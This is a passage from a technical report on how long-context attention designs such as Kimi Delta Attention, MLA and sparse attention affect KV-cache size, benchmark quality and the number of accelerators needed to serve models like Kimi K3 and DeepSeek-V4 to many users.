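The designs described so far all have a cache that grows with the text. Linear attention replaces that cache with a fixed-size state. According to Kimi K3's model card, 69 of its 93 layers use a form of linear attention called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), and the other 24 use MLA and attend to the whole text. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes the model as a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model from the year before.

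As codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, explains, each KDA head keeps a single table of 128 by 128 numbers in place of a cache with an entry for every token. The table associates keys with values. When a new token arrives, the head first lets the old contents fade a little. It then multiplies the table by the token's key to retrieve the value now associated with that key, compares this with the token's new value, and writes the difference into the table:

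new table = faded table + step size × key × (new value − retrieved value).

Suppose a program sets a timeout to 30 seconds and later changes it to 60. An idealised head would retrieve 30 for the key "timeout" and add the difference between the new and old values to the table, so that the next retrieval gives 60. The head reads from the table by multiplying it by the token's query. The work per token is the same whether ten tokens came before or a million.

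The way the table's contents fade affects how well a model performs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a smaller model that also uses three KDA layers for each layer of full attention, compares KDA with an older method, Gated DeltaNet. Gated DeltaNet fades a head's whole table at one rate, while KDA has a separate rate for each row, so it can keep some information longer than the rest. In experiments with models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, switching to KDA raised scores by 2 to 4 percentage points on information extraction and educational tasks, and by about 2 to 6 on mathematics.

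With 96 heads in each of 69 layers, K3's tables contain 108 million numbers, or 434 megabytes at four bytes each. The MLA layers store that much for about 16,000 tokens, so the tables save nothing on short texts but a lot on long ones. The 24 MLA layers store 24 × 576 × 2 = 27,648 bytes per token, or about 28 gigabytes for a million tokens. If all 93 layers used MLA, the cache would take up about 105 gigabytes, according to the Kimi K3 guide for SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

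A fixed-size state makes it harder to reuse earlier work. LMSYS (2026), the group behind SGLang, points out that an ordinary cache adds new entries without changing existing ones. Two requests that begin with the same 100,000 tokens can therefore share one copy of that part. A KDA table changes with every token and cannot be returned to an earlier state, so a service needs a saved copy of the state at any point it will resume from.

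K3's attention design reduces memory use much more than computation. At a million tokens, its cache is about 19 times smaller than that of Llama 3.1 405B. But during decoding, the 96 heads in each MLA layer compare their long queries with the latent vector cached for every earlier token. Across the 24 layers, this takes roughly 5 million FLOP per earlier token, compared with 8.26 million for Llama. At a million tokens, attention therefore needs about 24 times as much arithmetic as the active weights.

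Moonshot AI has since addressed this. Raschka reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps the 69 KDA layers but uses DeepSeek's sparse attention in the other 24, where an indexer selects up to 2,048 tokens. GLM-5.3-Flash, from another Chinese developer, also combines KDA, MLA and sparse attention. Developers are therefore starting to combine the two routes.

### The cache at a million tokens

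| Model | Bytes per token | Cache at 1 million tokens | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516,096 | 516 GB | calculated from its dimensions |
| DeepSeek-V1 | about 389,000 | 389 GB | 437 times V4.1-Flash |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 50,000 | 50 GB | ten times V4-Pro |
| Kimi K3 | 27,648 | 28 GB | calculated; includes 0.4 GB of fixed state |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 5,000 | 5 GB | calculated from its settings |
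| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3,600 | 3.6 GB | four times V4.1-Flash |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 | 0.9 GB | published by DeepSeek |

The figures for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V1 are hypothetical because their developers didn't train them for such long contexts. The cache for one request would fill the memory of more than six H100s with Llama, but the same request's cache takes up about 1% of one H100's memory with V4.1-Flash.

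Newer attention designs weaken the first step of the argument, that long contexts raise the computation and memory each token needs. Longer contexts still raise both, but the size of the increase depends on the design. Going from a short context to a million tokens multiplies the arithmetic per output token by about 11 for Llama 3.1 405B, by almost 3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and by 1.25 for V4.1-Flash on DeepSeek's weighted count. The factor is about 25 for K3, so not every recent model keeps the increase small. An observer therefore can't infer from a million-token window alone that a service needs a lot of hardware for each user.

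### What the savings may cost in quality

A smaller cache is useful only if the model can still retrieve the information it needs. An HCA entry represents 128 tokens with 512 numbers, so it is unlikely to preserve every digit of a serial number. A CSA entry is much more detailed, but the indexer may fail to select it. Questions that depend on the whole text are even harder for sparse attention. Counting how often a name appears in 2,500 pages may require more entries than the model selects at once, though it can select different entries in each layer and for each token it writes.

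A fixed-size state has the most basic limitation, since it can hold only a limited amount of information. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the proof. Everything the model knows about the earlier text has to pass through the state, so the state's size in bits limits how much the model can know about that text. If a text contains enough independent facts, and any of them may be needed later, the model has to lose some. An ordinary cache avoids this because it grows with the text.

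Chen and colleagues also ran a small experiment on exact retrieval. A model with a state of only 64 numbers gave the wrong answer 99.4% of the time. Adding one layer of global attention reduced the error rate to zero. They acknowledge that the two models don't use equal amounts of memory, because the extra layer brings a growing cache. The result still shows why K3 keeps 24 global layers. Chen and colleagues distinguish the proof from their broader claim that the whole field is converging on such mixed designs, which they call a conjecture.

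At a million tokens, K3 is still far from the proven limit. With a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, the plain text of a million-token input takes up roughly 2 megabytes, while K3's tables take up 434 megabytes. The practical difficulty is interference. Each key is a list of 128 numbers, so at most 128 keys can be independent of each other. Beyond that, as codepointer notes, keys have to overlap, and retrieving one value brings up traces of others. The head also has to select what to store before the question arrives. How much this harms the answers depends on what the model learned in training, and only tests can show that.

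DeepSeek tested V4 on two benchmarks with a million tokens of context. MRCR measures retrieval by having the model reproduce one passage from a long conversation that contains several very similar ones. In CorpusQA, the model answers questions about a large collection of documents, which DeepSeek considers closer to real use.

| Model | MRCR at 1 million tokens | CorpusQA at 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
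| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.7 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |

V4-Pro beat one leading closed model of early 2026 and lost to another, so a model with a 5-gigabyte cache can get competitive results at full length. The scores are still far from perfect. On MRCR, V4's retrieval was stable up to 128,000 tokens and declined visibly beyond that. The decline may be due to compression, or to training that mostly used shorter texts.

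The scores also depend heavily on how long the model reasons before it answers. Without any reasoning, V4-Pro scored 44.7 on MRCR and 35.6 on CorpusQA, with the same attention design and cache. The benchmarks therefore measure how well the model uses its cache as well as what the cache retains, and long reasoning might make up for some of the information lost in compression.

V4.1-Flash has about a quarter of V4-Flash's cache per token. On LongBench-V2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, it scored 45.2 before any training as an assistant, compared with 44.7 for V4-Flash and 51.5 for V4-Pro. But V4.1-Flash also has nearly twice as many parameters as V4-Flash, and DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion, which could hide a loss from the smaller cache.

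For K3, Kimi reports 74.7 on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning across several long documents, ahead of Claude Fable 5 (70.0) and GPT-5.6 Sol (73.7). The test's inputs average about 100,000 tokens, a tenth of K3's window, so the score is little evidence of how well K3 uses the rest. Kimi also ran K3 on BrowseComp, whose questions require long web searches. K3 scored 90.4 when it could use the full window, and 91.2 when the software condensed the conversation each time it reached 300,000 tokens. The difference is small, but on this task the last 700,000 tokens of the window brought no benefit over a summary. Long windows seem to help with some very long tasks. In DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for V4.1-Flash, raising the limit to a million tokens further improved results on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of hard computer tasks.

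These results make a severe loss of quality unlikely on the kinds of task tested, but they can't rule out a smaller loss, or a severe one in rare cases. Developers ran most of the tests themselves, and the models they compared differ in size, data and training as well as in attention. A clean comparison would require training the same model a second time with standard attention, which is expensive for a model with more than a trillion parameters. Average scores can also hide rare failures, such as an indexer missing the one clause in a contract that matters. DeepSeek warns that selection errors and approximately rebuilt windows may degrade V4.1-Flash "in untested boundary cases", although its own tests found no systematic problem.

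### Closed models

Claude Opus 4.6 did best on both million-token benchmarks, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how much memory or computation it used. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the attention designs of their leading models, so outsiders have to infer these requirements. The three companies presumably know DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's methods, which are public, and are unlikely to use standard attention in every layer without a good reason. They may also have better methods of their own, or may accept using more memory and computation for more reliable retrieval.

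OpenAI's surcharge on long requests suggests that long contexts still cost it more per token, but it may also reflect what customers with long documents are willing to pay. An estimate of how many accelerators a closed model uses therefore depends on which open model stands in for it. The cache size differs by a factor of 580 between Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

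## How many accelerators one copy of a model needs

The smallest serving unit is the fewest accelerators that can hold one copy of a model's weights, the caches in use and some working memory, and still answer fast enough. A larger service mostly repeats this unit or a bigger version of it. According to the second step of the argument, serving such models takes tens of thousands of accelerators, and the size of the unit shows how much of that number is due to the model itself.

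### The memory bound

Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, give a lower bound on the number of chips:

accelerators = (parameters × bytes per parameter + runtime memory) ÷ (usable share × HBM per accelerator), rounded up.

Runtime memory covers the KV caches, intermediate results and communication buffers. The usable share of memory is normally 0.8 to 0.9, because the software reserves some and loses some to gaps between blocks. The bound depends on total parameters, not active ones.

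Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, as measured from the downloaded files by Hyperstack, a cloud company. A copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, is the same size. At exactly 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take up only 1.4 terabytes. The experts use about 4.25 bits per parameter, because every 32 numbers share a scale factor, and they take up 1.45 terabytes. Attention and the other parts that every token uses are at higher precision, according to Kimi's published configuration file, and they add about 0.11 terabytes.

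The table applies the bound to these weights alone, with no runtime memory, and compares it with setups that work.

| Accelerator | HBM per chip | Memory bound for K3's weights | Chips in a working setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 22 to 25 | 32 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 13 to 14 | 16 |
| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB | 10 to 11 | 16 |
| Nvidia B300 or GB300 | 288 GB | 7 | 8 |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 7 | 8 |

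The working setups are larger partly because servers usually hold eight chips and the software divides a model most easily into equal parts. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running models, and its guide *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) notes that K3 "can barely fit" in one eight-chip B300 server. The H100 setup comes from Hyperstack, which offered the full million-token window for $64 an hour.

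Smaller models need fewer accelerators. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 4-bit weights take up 900 gigabytes, according to *HyPAIC* (2026), so four 288-gigabyte chips can hold them. vLLM (2026) ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on two GB300s with 4-bit weights and on four with 8-bit weights.

### How many long contexts fit beside the weights

An eight-chip B300 server has between 280 and 510 gigabytes of memory left after loading K3's weights, depending on how much of its total memory is usable. A million-token K3 cache takes 28 gigabytes, so 10 to 18 caches would fit if the software could divide each one evenly among the chips.

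Ordinary tensor parallelism doesn't allow this. It gives each chip some of the attention heads, but in MLA all the heads read the same latent, so each chip needs a full copy of the MLA cache. With eight copies of the cache, the server has room for only one or two million-token requests, or about twice as many with an 8-bit cache.

Nvidia's *Think Smart and Ask an Encyclopedia-Sized Question* describes a way around this, called Helix. For attention, Helix divides the cached text among the chips, much as context parallelism does. The same chips then divide up the experts for the next part of the layer. In Nvidia's simulation of DeepSeek-R1, an older model, with a hypothetical million-token context, Helix served up to 32 times as many users as the best earlier method at the same speed. Measured gains are much smaller so far. vLLM's prototype of a similar method for K3 raised throughput by 40%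 on selected workloads.

A rack has far more room. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 joins 72 chips, each with up to 288 gigabytes according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA details Blackwell Ultra GB300*, for a total of 20.7 terabytes. (Nvidia rounds this down to 20.) One copy of K3's weights leaves about 19 terabytes, before any allowance for working memory. How many million-token caches fit in that space depends on the attention design:

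- 58 caches of 328 gigabytes each, the size for a 70-billion-parameter model with standard grouped-query attention, which stores 320 kibibytes per token according to Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*
- nearly 700 of K3's own caches
- about 21,000 of 0.89 gigabytes each, the size for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

The first and last cases are hypothetical because they combine K3's weights with other models' caches. In all three cases, the rack couldn't serve that many users at a good speed. Its total memory bandwidth is 576 terabytes per second, so reading its full memory once takes 36 milliseconds. If attention reads every cache in full for each new token, as with standard attention or K3, each user gets at most 28 tokens per second. At 30% of rated bandwidth, which Epoch AI found in real systems, each user would get about 8.

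With DeepSeek's small caches, arithmetic speed becomes the problem instead. Generating 35 tokens per second for each of 21,000 users would take over 40% of the rack's peak 8-bit speed for K3's active weights alone. Filling those caches would first take more than three hours at peak speed, not counting attention. So once a rack holds the model, adding memory does little to increase how many active users it can serve unless bandwidth and arithmetic speed grow too.

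### Why operators use more chips than the minimum

Using extra chips to answer a single user faster helps surprisingly little. In vLLM's tests, one K3 user got 111 output tokens per second on eight GB300s and 118 on sixteen, with inputs of about 8,000 tokens.

Reading the weights takes only a small part of the time per token. Many of the weights each token uses are stored at 16 bits, so the chips read roughly 137 gigabytes per token, rather than the 52 they would read if all the weights were stored at 4 bits. Eight GB300s can read 137 gigabytes in about 2 milliseconds, but each token took 9. Much of the remaining time is spent exchanging data between chips and starting thousands of small programs one after another, and adding chips doesn't shorten those steps.

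Speculative decoding helps much more. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. In vLLM's tests, K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per pass for code and 2.6 for creative writing. Speed for one user rose to 331 tokens per second on eight chips and 370 on sixteen.

A better reason to use more chips is to serve many users efficiently. K3 sends each token to 16 of 896 experts, so with 56 users in a batch, each expert receives an average of one token per step, and the chips read that expert's weights to process just one token. Raising the average to 100 tokens requires a batch of 5,600 users, whose caches would not fit in one server.

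Expert parallelism makes such batches possible by placing different experts on different chips. Each chip holds 181 gigabytes of K3's experts when there are eight chips, but only 23 gigabytes when there are 64, which leaves more space for caches. Some of this gain disappears if every chip keeps a copy of the weights outside the experts, as in layouts where each chip handles attention for its own users. The extra cache space is a large part of why Kimi recommends 64 or more accelerators, although eight can run the model.

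Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers instead. One group of chips computes the first layers and passes its results to the next group. This requires much less communication, so it suits slower links between servers, but each token still has to go through all the groups in turn. Lambda, another cloud company, runs K3 this way on two eight-chip servers, with tensor parallelism inside each server. Meta used the same layout to run Llama 3.1 405B on 16 H100s; Xu and colleagues calculate a bound of 13 for the 16-bit weights. *WavePP* (2026), which develops a faster form of pipeline parallelism for prefill, tested K3 on eight GPUs with up to 32 simultaneous requests of 262,144 tokens. Each request shared 90% of its text with earlier ones, which greatly reduced the work.

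### What a scale-up domain adds

Xu and colleagues use Llama 3.1 405B to calculate how fast the links between accelerators have to be for tensor parallelism. The model has 126 layers, and each needs two exchanges of results per token, for a total of 252. If the time allowed per token is 10 to 25 milliseconds, and communication can use a tenth of that, each exchange has to finish in 4 to 10 microseconds. The messages are only about 33 kilobytes, so most of this time is latency rather than data transfer.

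Prefill needs bandwidth instead. If eight chips process 8,192 tokens at a time and each exchange has to finish in 1 to 2 milliseconds, each chip has to send 235 to 470 gigabytes per second. An ordinary data-center network offers up to about 100 gigabytes per second per port, and several chips may share a port. Its delays are also longer and less predictable.

A scale-up domain meets both requirements for all the chips in it. In Nvidia's 72-chip racks, each chip has 1.8 terabytes per second of link bandwidth, counting both directions, so an operator can spread K3's experts over dozens of chips without sending tokens through the slower network. The domain only has to be large enough for one copy of the model, since separate copies handle separate requests and don't exchange data for each token.

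Nvidia's Kimi K3 guide reports results for newer and older hardware on a benchmark that replays coding-agent sessions. The median input was 64,000 tokens, 90% of it already cached. Sixteen of the newer GB300s served 24 sessions at once, at a median of 58 output tokens per second each. Thirty-two older H200s, in four servers, served four sessions at 40 tokens per second. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hardware, because the H200 setup had no speculative decoding and used pipeline parallelism and a 16-bit cache. It still shows that the number of chips needed to hold a model is a poor guide to how many people those chips can serve.

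### Separate machines for prefill and decode

Prefill needs arithmetic speed and decode usually needs bandwidth, so a layout that suits one may waste capacity on the other. A long prefill can also occupy the chips for many seconds, during which other users on the same machine may see their output slow down or stop. Nvidia's guide warns that a long prefill may keep a server from answering a routine health check within three seconds, and that the management software may then restart the server although nothing is wrong.

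Many operators therefore run prefill and decode on separate machines, with the prefill machines sending each finished cache over the network to the decode machines. Kimi's own service works this way. This raises the minimum number of chips, because each side needs its own copy of the weights. vLLM tested a K3 setup with eight chips for prefill and sixteen for decode, and Nvidia's largest recipe uses 48 GB200s. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the smallest unit DeepSeek reports uses 32 chips for prefill alone.

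Separating prefill from decode isn't always worthwhile at this scale. In Nvidia's benchmark, two eight-chip copies of K3 that each did both jobs served 36 sessions at 56 tokens per second each, with a median wait of half a second for the first token. When one copy did only prefill and the other only decode, the same 16 chips served 18 sessions at 78 tokens per second each, and the median wait rose to 4.8 seconds. Users got faster output, but the chips produced about a third less text in total. A service with hundreds of chips can adjust the balance between the two groups much more finely, so these figures may not apply to the largest operators.

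### Where caches go between requests

A programmer may spend ten minutes reading an answer before asking the next question. Keeping the conversation's cache in HBM all that time would waste the most expensive memory in the system, so operators move it to the server's ordinary memory or to solid-state drives (SSDs).

Li and colleagues put typical bandwidth at tens to hundreds of gigabytes per second for ordinary memory and a few gigabytes per second for an SSD. K3's 28-gigabyte cache would take about 0.3 seconds to load from memory at 100 gigabytes per second, or about 6 seconds from an SSD at 5 gigabytes per second. Loading is much faster than recomputing the cache, which takes roughly 9.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, estimated from K3's published dimensions, or about a minute on eight GB300s. With standard attention, loading may be slower than recomputing. Llama 3.1 405B's 516-gigabyte cache would take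 over 100 seconds to load from an SSD at that speed, longer than Meta's 128 chips took to compute it.

In vLLM's Kimi K3 recipe for AMD chips, the prefill server sets aside 2.4 terabytes of ordinary memory for stored caches, enough for about 170 conversations of a million tokens each at 8-bit precision. A GB300 rack has 17 terabytes of ordinary memory.

Each saved copy of K3's fixed-size tables takes hundreds of megabytes, so vLLM saves them only at certain points. It always saves one at the end of a prompt, where the next turn of a conversation usually begins. It can also save copies at regular intervals, such as every 32,000 tokens. For text that different requests share, such as a company's standing instructions, it can wait until the text appears a second time before saving a copy.

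Offloading reduces the number of accelerators a service needs, since only users who are receiving an answer at that moment take up HBM.

### Hardware for long contexts

The main hardware change has been more memory per chip, from 80 gigabytes on the H100 to 288 on the GB300 and AMD's MI355X. Both newer chips are in use, and the K3 recipes cover them. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* listed the GB300 rack as Nvidia's top inference system before the next generation, Vera Rubin.

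Nvidia has also designed a chip for long inputs, Rubin CPX, which it announced in September 2025 and planned to sell from the end of 2026. The chip is for prefill only. Prefill depends much less on memory bandwidth than decoding does, so the chip can use cheaper graphics memory instead of HBM. None of the K3 setups described above uses Rubin CPX.

High-bandwidth flash could further reduce the minimum hardware needed to run one copy of a model. It has much faster connections than an SSD and stores far more than HBM for the same money. *HyPAIC* proposes a personal computer that uses it to run models with more than a trillion parameters. If such machines become practical, one person could run a model of that size at home, though probably slowly with long contexts.

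### From one copy to tens of thousands of chips

A single million-token request can therefore run on four to eight of the newest accelerators, or about 32 H100s. An operator who wants a faster answer may use a hundred or more; Meta used 128. Closed models may be larger than K3, but a model with ten times K3's parameters, stored in the same format, would take up 15.6 terabytes and still fit in one 72-chip rack.

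Hardware on this scale is common and hard to spot. The eight GB300s that hold K3 draw about 11 kilowatts, at 1,400 watts per chip, and anyone can rent the equivalent by the hour. If an AI developer needs tens of thousands of accelerators, it must need them to serve many people at once or to train the model.

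## How many accelerators it takes to serve many users

Eight recent accelerators can hold Kimi K3 and answer a request, but a public service has to answer thousands of requests at once. The number of accelerators it needs depends on how many requests can share the same chips, and long contexts make sharing less effective.

### Batching

A batch is the group of requests that one copy of a model processes together, so that they share each read of the weights. Serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang use continuous batching, updating the batch after every decode step. A new request can join as soon as there is room, and a finished one leaves without delaying the others.

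Feng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *SnowballCost*, measured how much this helps by running a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on four A800s and raising the number of simultaneous requests from one to 64. With answers of 2,000 tokens, total output rose 42-fold, from 175 to 7,380 tokens per second. With answers of 32,000 tokens, it rose only 22-fold, from 171 to 3,842. A single request ran at almost the same speed in both cases, so longer answers slowed output noticeably only when many requests shared the chips.

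The formula they fitted to these measurements shows where the time goes. For this model and hardware, one decode step takes about

5.7 ms + 0.035 ms × requests + 8.2 ms × millions of tokens in all the caches together.

About two thirds of the first term is fixed overhead, and the rest is the time to read the weights. All the requests share both. The last term is the time to read the caches, which the requests can't share. When 64 requests average 1,000 tokens of context, reading the caches takes about 0.5 of the step's 8.5 milliseconds. When they average 16,000 tokens, it takes about 8.4 of 16 milliseconds. Feng and colleagues left two runs with 65,000-token answers out of the fit, and the formula predicted them to within 1%.

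Long contexts also limit how many requests fit in a batch. In another test, a 72-billion-parameter model ran on eight A800s, and the memory left after loading the weights could hold fewer than ten requests at the full length of 131,000 tokens. When eleven requests grew to about that length, they could not all run at once, and each took three times as long as with only two requests.

### Epoch AI's estimate

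In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much text the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. The chips, 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed they all sat in 72-chip racks.

Every request in the estimate has 1,000 tokens of output and an input of 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 tokens. The shortest input is slightly above the average on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. The middle length is typical of coding agents, and the longest represents a long agent session.

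For each stage, Epoch AI calculates how long the arithmetic and the memory traffic each take, and uses the larger figure. With 8,000-token inputs and a batch of *B* requests on a GB200 rack, prefill takes about 1 × *B* milliseconds of arithmetic and hardly any memory time. Generating all 1,000 output tokens takes 0.5 × *B* milliseconds of arithmetic and 868 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds of memory traffic. The 868 milliseconds is the time spent reading the weights, once per token.

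Each stage thus leaves either the memory or the arithmetic units mostly idle. Operators exploit this with chunked prefill, which cuts new inputs into pieces and processes them during the decode steps of other requests. The two kinds of work then overlap, and the time for the whole batch is roughly

the larger of 1.5 × *B* and 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds.

With 100 requests, the memory term is larger than the arithmetic term, and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens per second. Adding requests raises output until the two terms are equal at 869 requests and about 667,000 tokens per second. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and a larger batch slows each user's responses without raising total output. With 25,000-token inputs, the two terms are equal at 130 requests, because attention makes the arithmetic in prefill grow faster than the input length.

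These figures assume perfect hardware, and the method behind them overestimated the speed of real benchmark runs by a factor of five on average, though by less for the fastest runs. Epoch AI therefore fitted three corrections to its 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture: 65% of peak arithmetic speed, the 30% of peak bandwidth mentioned earlier, and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. Epoch AI also allowed for speculative decoding, which it expects to multiply total output by 1.6 to 2. The resulting estimate for a GB200 rack with 8,000-token inputs is 400,000 tokens per second. This is an extrapolation, because even the largest benchmark runs used systems much smaller than a full rack.

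Multiplied across all the racks, the estimates are:

| Input per request | Output of all 3.4 million GPUs (tokens per second) | Output per GPU (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 5,900 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 1,800 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 150 |

An input 16 times as long reduces output by a factor of 40.

### A fleet for 100,000 simultaneous users

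Suppose a service has 100,000 users at once, each receiving 35 tokens per second, the lowest speed that Epoch AI considers acceptable. Together they need 3.5 million tokens per second. Dividing this by the output per GPU gives about 600 GPUs for 8,000-token inputs, 2,000 for 25,000-token inputs and 24,000 for 128,000-token inputs.

A simultaneous user here is a person or agent with a request in progress. At 35 tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer takes 29 seconds, including the wait for the first token. Someone who makes ten such requests a day is active for less than five minutes, so 100,000 simultaneous users would represent about 30 million such people if their requests were spread evenly over the day. Agents are active for much longer. An agent that works all afternoon may have a request in progress for most of that time, and a programmer can run several at once.

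The 24,000 GPUs are equal in arithmetic speed to roughly 60,000 H100s, so the second step of the argument holds on these assumptions, but it depends heavily on them. In this estimate, each request is a single turn, so the service processes all 128,000 input tokens from scratch to produce 1,000 output tokens. All users run the same model, with its particular form of attention. The fleet is also always fully busy, whereas a real service needs spare chips for busy hours and breakdowns. Epoch AI guesses from prices that K2.6 is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so leading closed models may need more hardware than K2.6 does.

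The first of these assumptions has the largest effect. Based on K2.6's published dimensions, prefilling 128,000 tokens takes a whole GB200 rack about 0.09 seconds at Epoch AI's 65% efficiency, and four fifths of that time is attention. Writing the answer takes only about 0.01 seconds of rack time. Nearly all of the 24,000 GPUs are therefore needed for prefill, and a service can avoid repeating that work.

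### Prompt caching and newer designs

Prompt caching reuses the KV cache of an earlier request. It works only if the new request begins with the same text, because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. If a user changes a word on page one, the service has to process the rest of the document again. Agents mostly avoid this problem because they add new text at the end.

Coding benchmarks indicate how much text agents reuse. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs real software. The model processed 20 million new input tokens and 420 million cached ones, so 95% of the input came from the cache. The share was 86% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi's figure for its own coding traffic is over 90%.

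Storing the caches on solid-state drives between requests costs much less than buying enough GPUs to hold them all. The default case in Lockwood's online calculator is 50 conversations of 128,000 tokens each with a 70-billion-parameter model. Their caches take up about 2.1 terabytes, which is more than three H100 servers can hold in HBM but fits easily on one server's 16 terabytes of solid-state drives.

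The table shows how caching and a newer attention design change the size of the fleet. The first three rows follow from Epoch AI's results. The others are estimates for GB200 racks, based on Epoch AI's efficiency figures and the published dimensions of K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These estimates could easily be off by a factor of two.

| Model | Input per request | Share already cached | GPUs for 100,000 simultaneous users |
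|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 8,000 | none | 600 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25,000 | none | 2,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 128,000 | none | 24,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 128,000 | 90% | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 128,000 | none | 10,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 128,000 | 90% | 1,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,000,000 | none | 170,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,000,000 | 90% | 28,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,000,000 | 99% | 3,500 |

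Caching 90% of the input cuts the number of GPUs K2.6 needs to about a quarter. The saving is less than tenfold because new tokens still attend to all the old ones and caching doesn't reduce the work of decode. V4-Pro has about 50% more active parameters than K2.6 but needs less than half as many GPUs at 128,000 tokens, because its compressed attention adds little computation to that required by the weights. Together, caching and compressed attention reduce the fleet from 24,000 GPUs to about 1,500.

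The last three rows show how many GPUs a service might need with a million-token window. If nothing is cached, serving 100,000 users takes about 170,000 GPUs, but that assumes each user sends 2,500 pages of new text every 29 seconds. The last row is closer to how an agent works late in a long session, when it adds perhaps 10,000 tokens at a time to a million-token conversation. That takes about 3,500 GPUs, roughly a fiftieth as many.

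So a service for 100,000 simultaneous users may or may not need tens of thousands of accelerators, even if every user has a million tokens of context. The largest services do need that many, because with ten times as many users, even the 3,500 GPUs in the last row become 35,000. A company that serves only its own staff could offer the same model and context window with a few racks.

### What longer contexts add to the cost of output

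Belcak and colleagues measured the effect of context length on decode alone. They ran three open models on H100s with vLLM, each on the smallest setup that could hold the model and a cache of the maximum length tested. Qwen 3 Coder Next, which has 80 billion parameters, ran on eight GPUs, and GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6 each ran on sixteen. For each context limit, they drew request lengths at random between zero and the limit and had the model write exactly 1,024 tokens per request. They increased the number of simultaneous requests until they found the highest total output, then converted that output into a dollar cost at $3.85 per GPU-hour.

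Raising the context limit from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens made each output token 3.6 times as expensive for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next. These increases are much smaller than the 16-fold increase in context because part of the time per step is spent on the weights and other work that doesn't depend on context length.

Real services may see a larger increase. The test requests were all beginnings of the same long text, so the server processed that text once and kept one shared copy of the cache in memory. Users with different documents each need a separate cache, so fewer requests fit in a batch. The measurement also excludes prefill, which dominates Epoch AI's result at 128,000 tokens.

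Belcak and colleagues use these costs to argue that models rarely need long contexts. Their main alternative is compaction. When a conversation reaches a set length, the model writes a short brief containing the task, the plan and anything else it needs to finish. The software then starts a new conversation with only the task and this brief. The software stores long documents in files, and the model searches them and reads only the relevant passages.

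Compaction changed Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on six benchmarks of long tasks by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's by between −3.3 and +4.4. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus scored 74.8% when limited to 24,000 tokens and 70.0% when it kept the full history. On AA-LCR, which has about 100,000 tokens of documents per question, reading the documents selectively raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 82% to 83% and Opus's from 65% to 84%.

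This is good evidence that many tasks don't need a long context, but weaker evidence about the longest tasks. In the SWE-bench runs without compaction, the median conversation peaked at 32,000 tokens for Opus and 18,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so most tasks never came near a long context. Smaller models also handled compaction less well. Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6% on SWE-bench Verified when limited to 16,000 tokens, mostly because it wrote so much that it had little room to make progress between compactions. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may still benefit from long contexts.

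The savings for customers are also hypothetical. Belcak and colleagues estimate that compaction would make the long tasks 2 to 9 times cheaper, but this assumes providers would lower prices for shorter contexts in line with the measurements on open models. At actual list prices, the 24,000-token limit cut the cost of the SWE-bench runs from $420 to $296 for Opus but raised it from $168 to $189 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote more output. An operator would still save hardware, because shorter contexts allow larger batches.

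### Very long answers

A context can also become long because the model writes a lot. Feng and colleagues describe the decode time of a single request with the formula

time = *c* × length + *d* × length²,

where the first term covers the weights and fixed delays, and the second covers the growing cache. For the 7-billion-parameter model on four A800s, the two terms are equal at about a million tokens. An answer of that length takes roughly three hours. On vLLM it took 1.8 times as long as a straight-line projection from a 131,000-token answer, and on SGLang 1.67 times as long.

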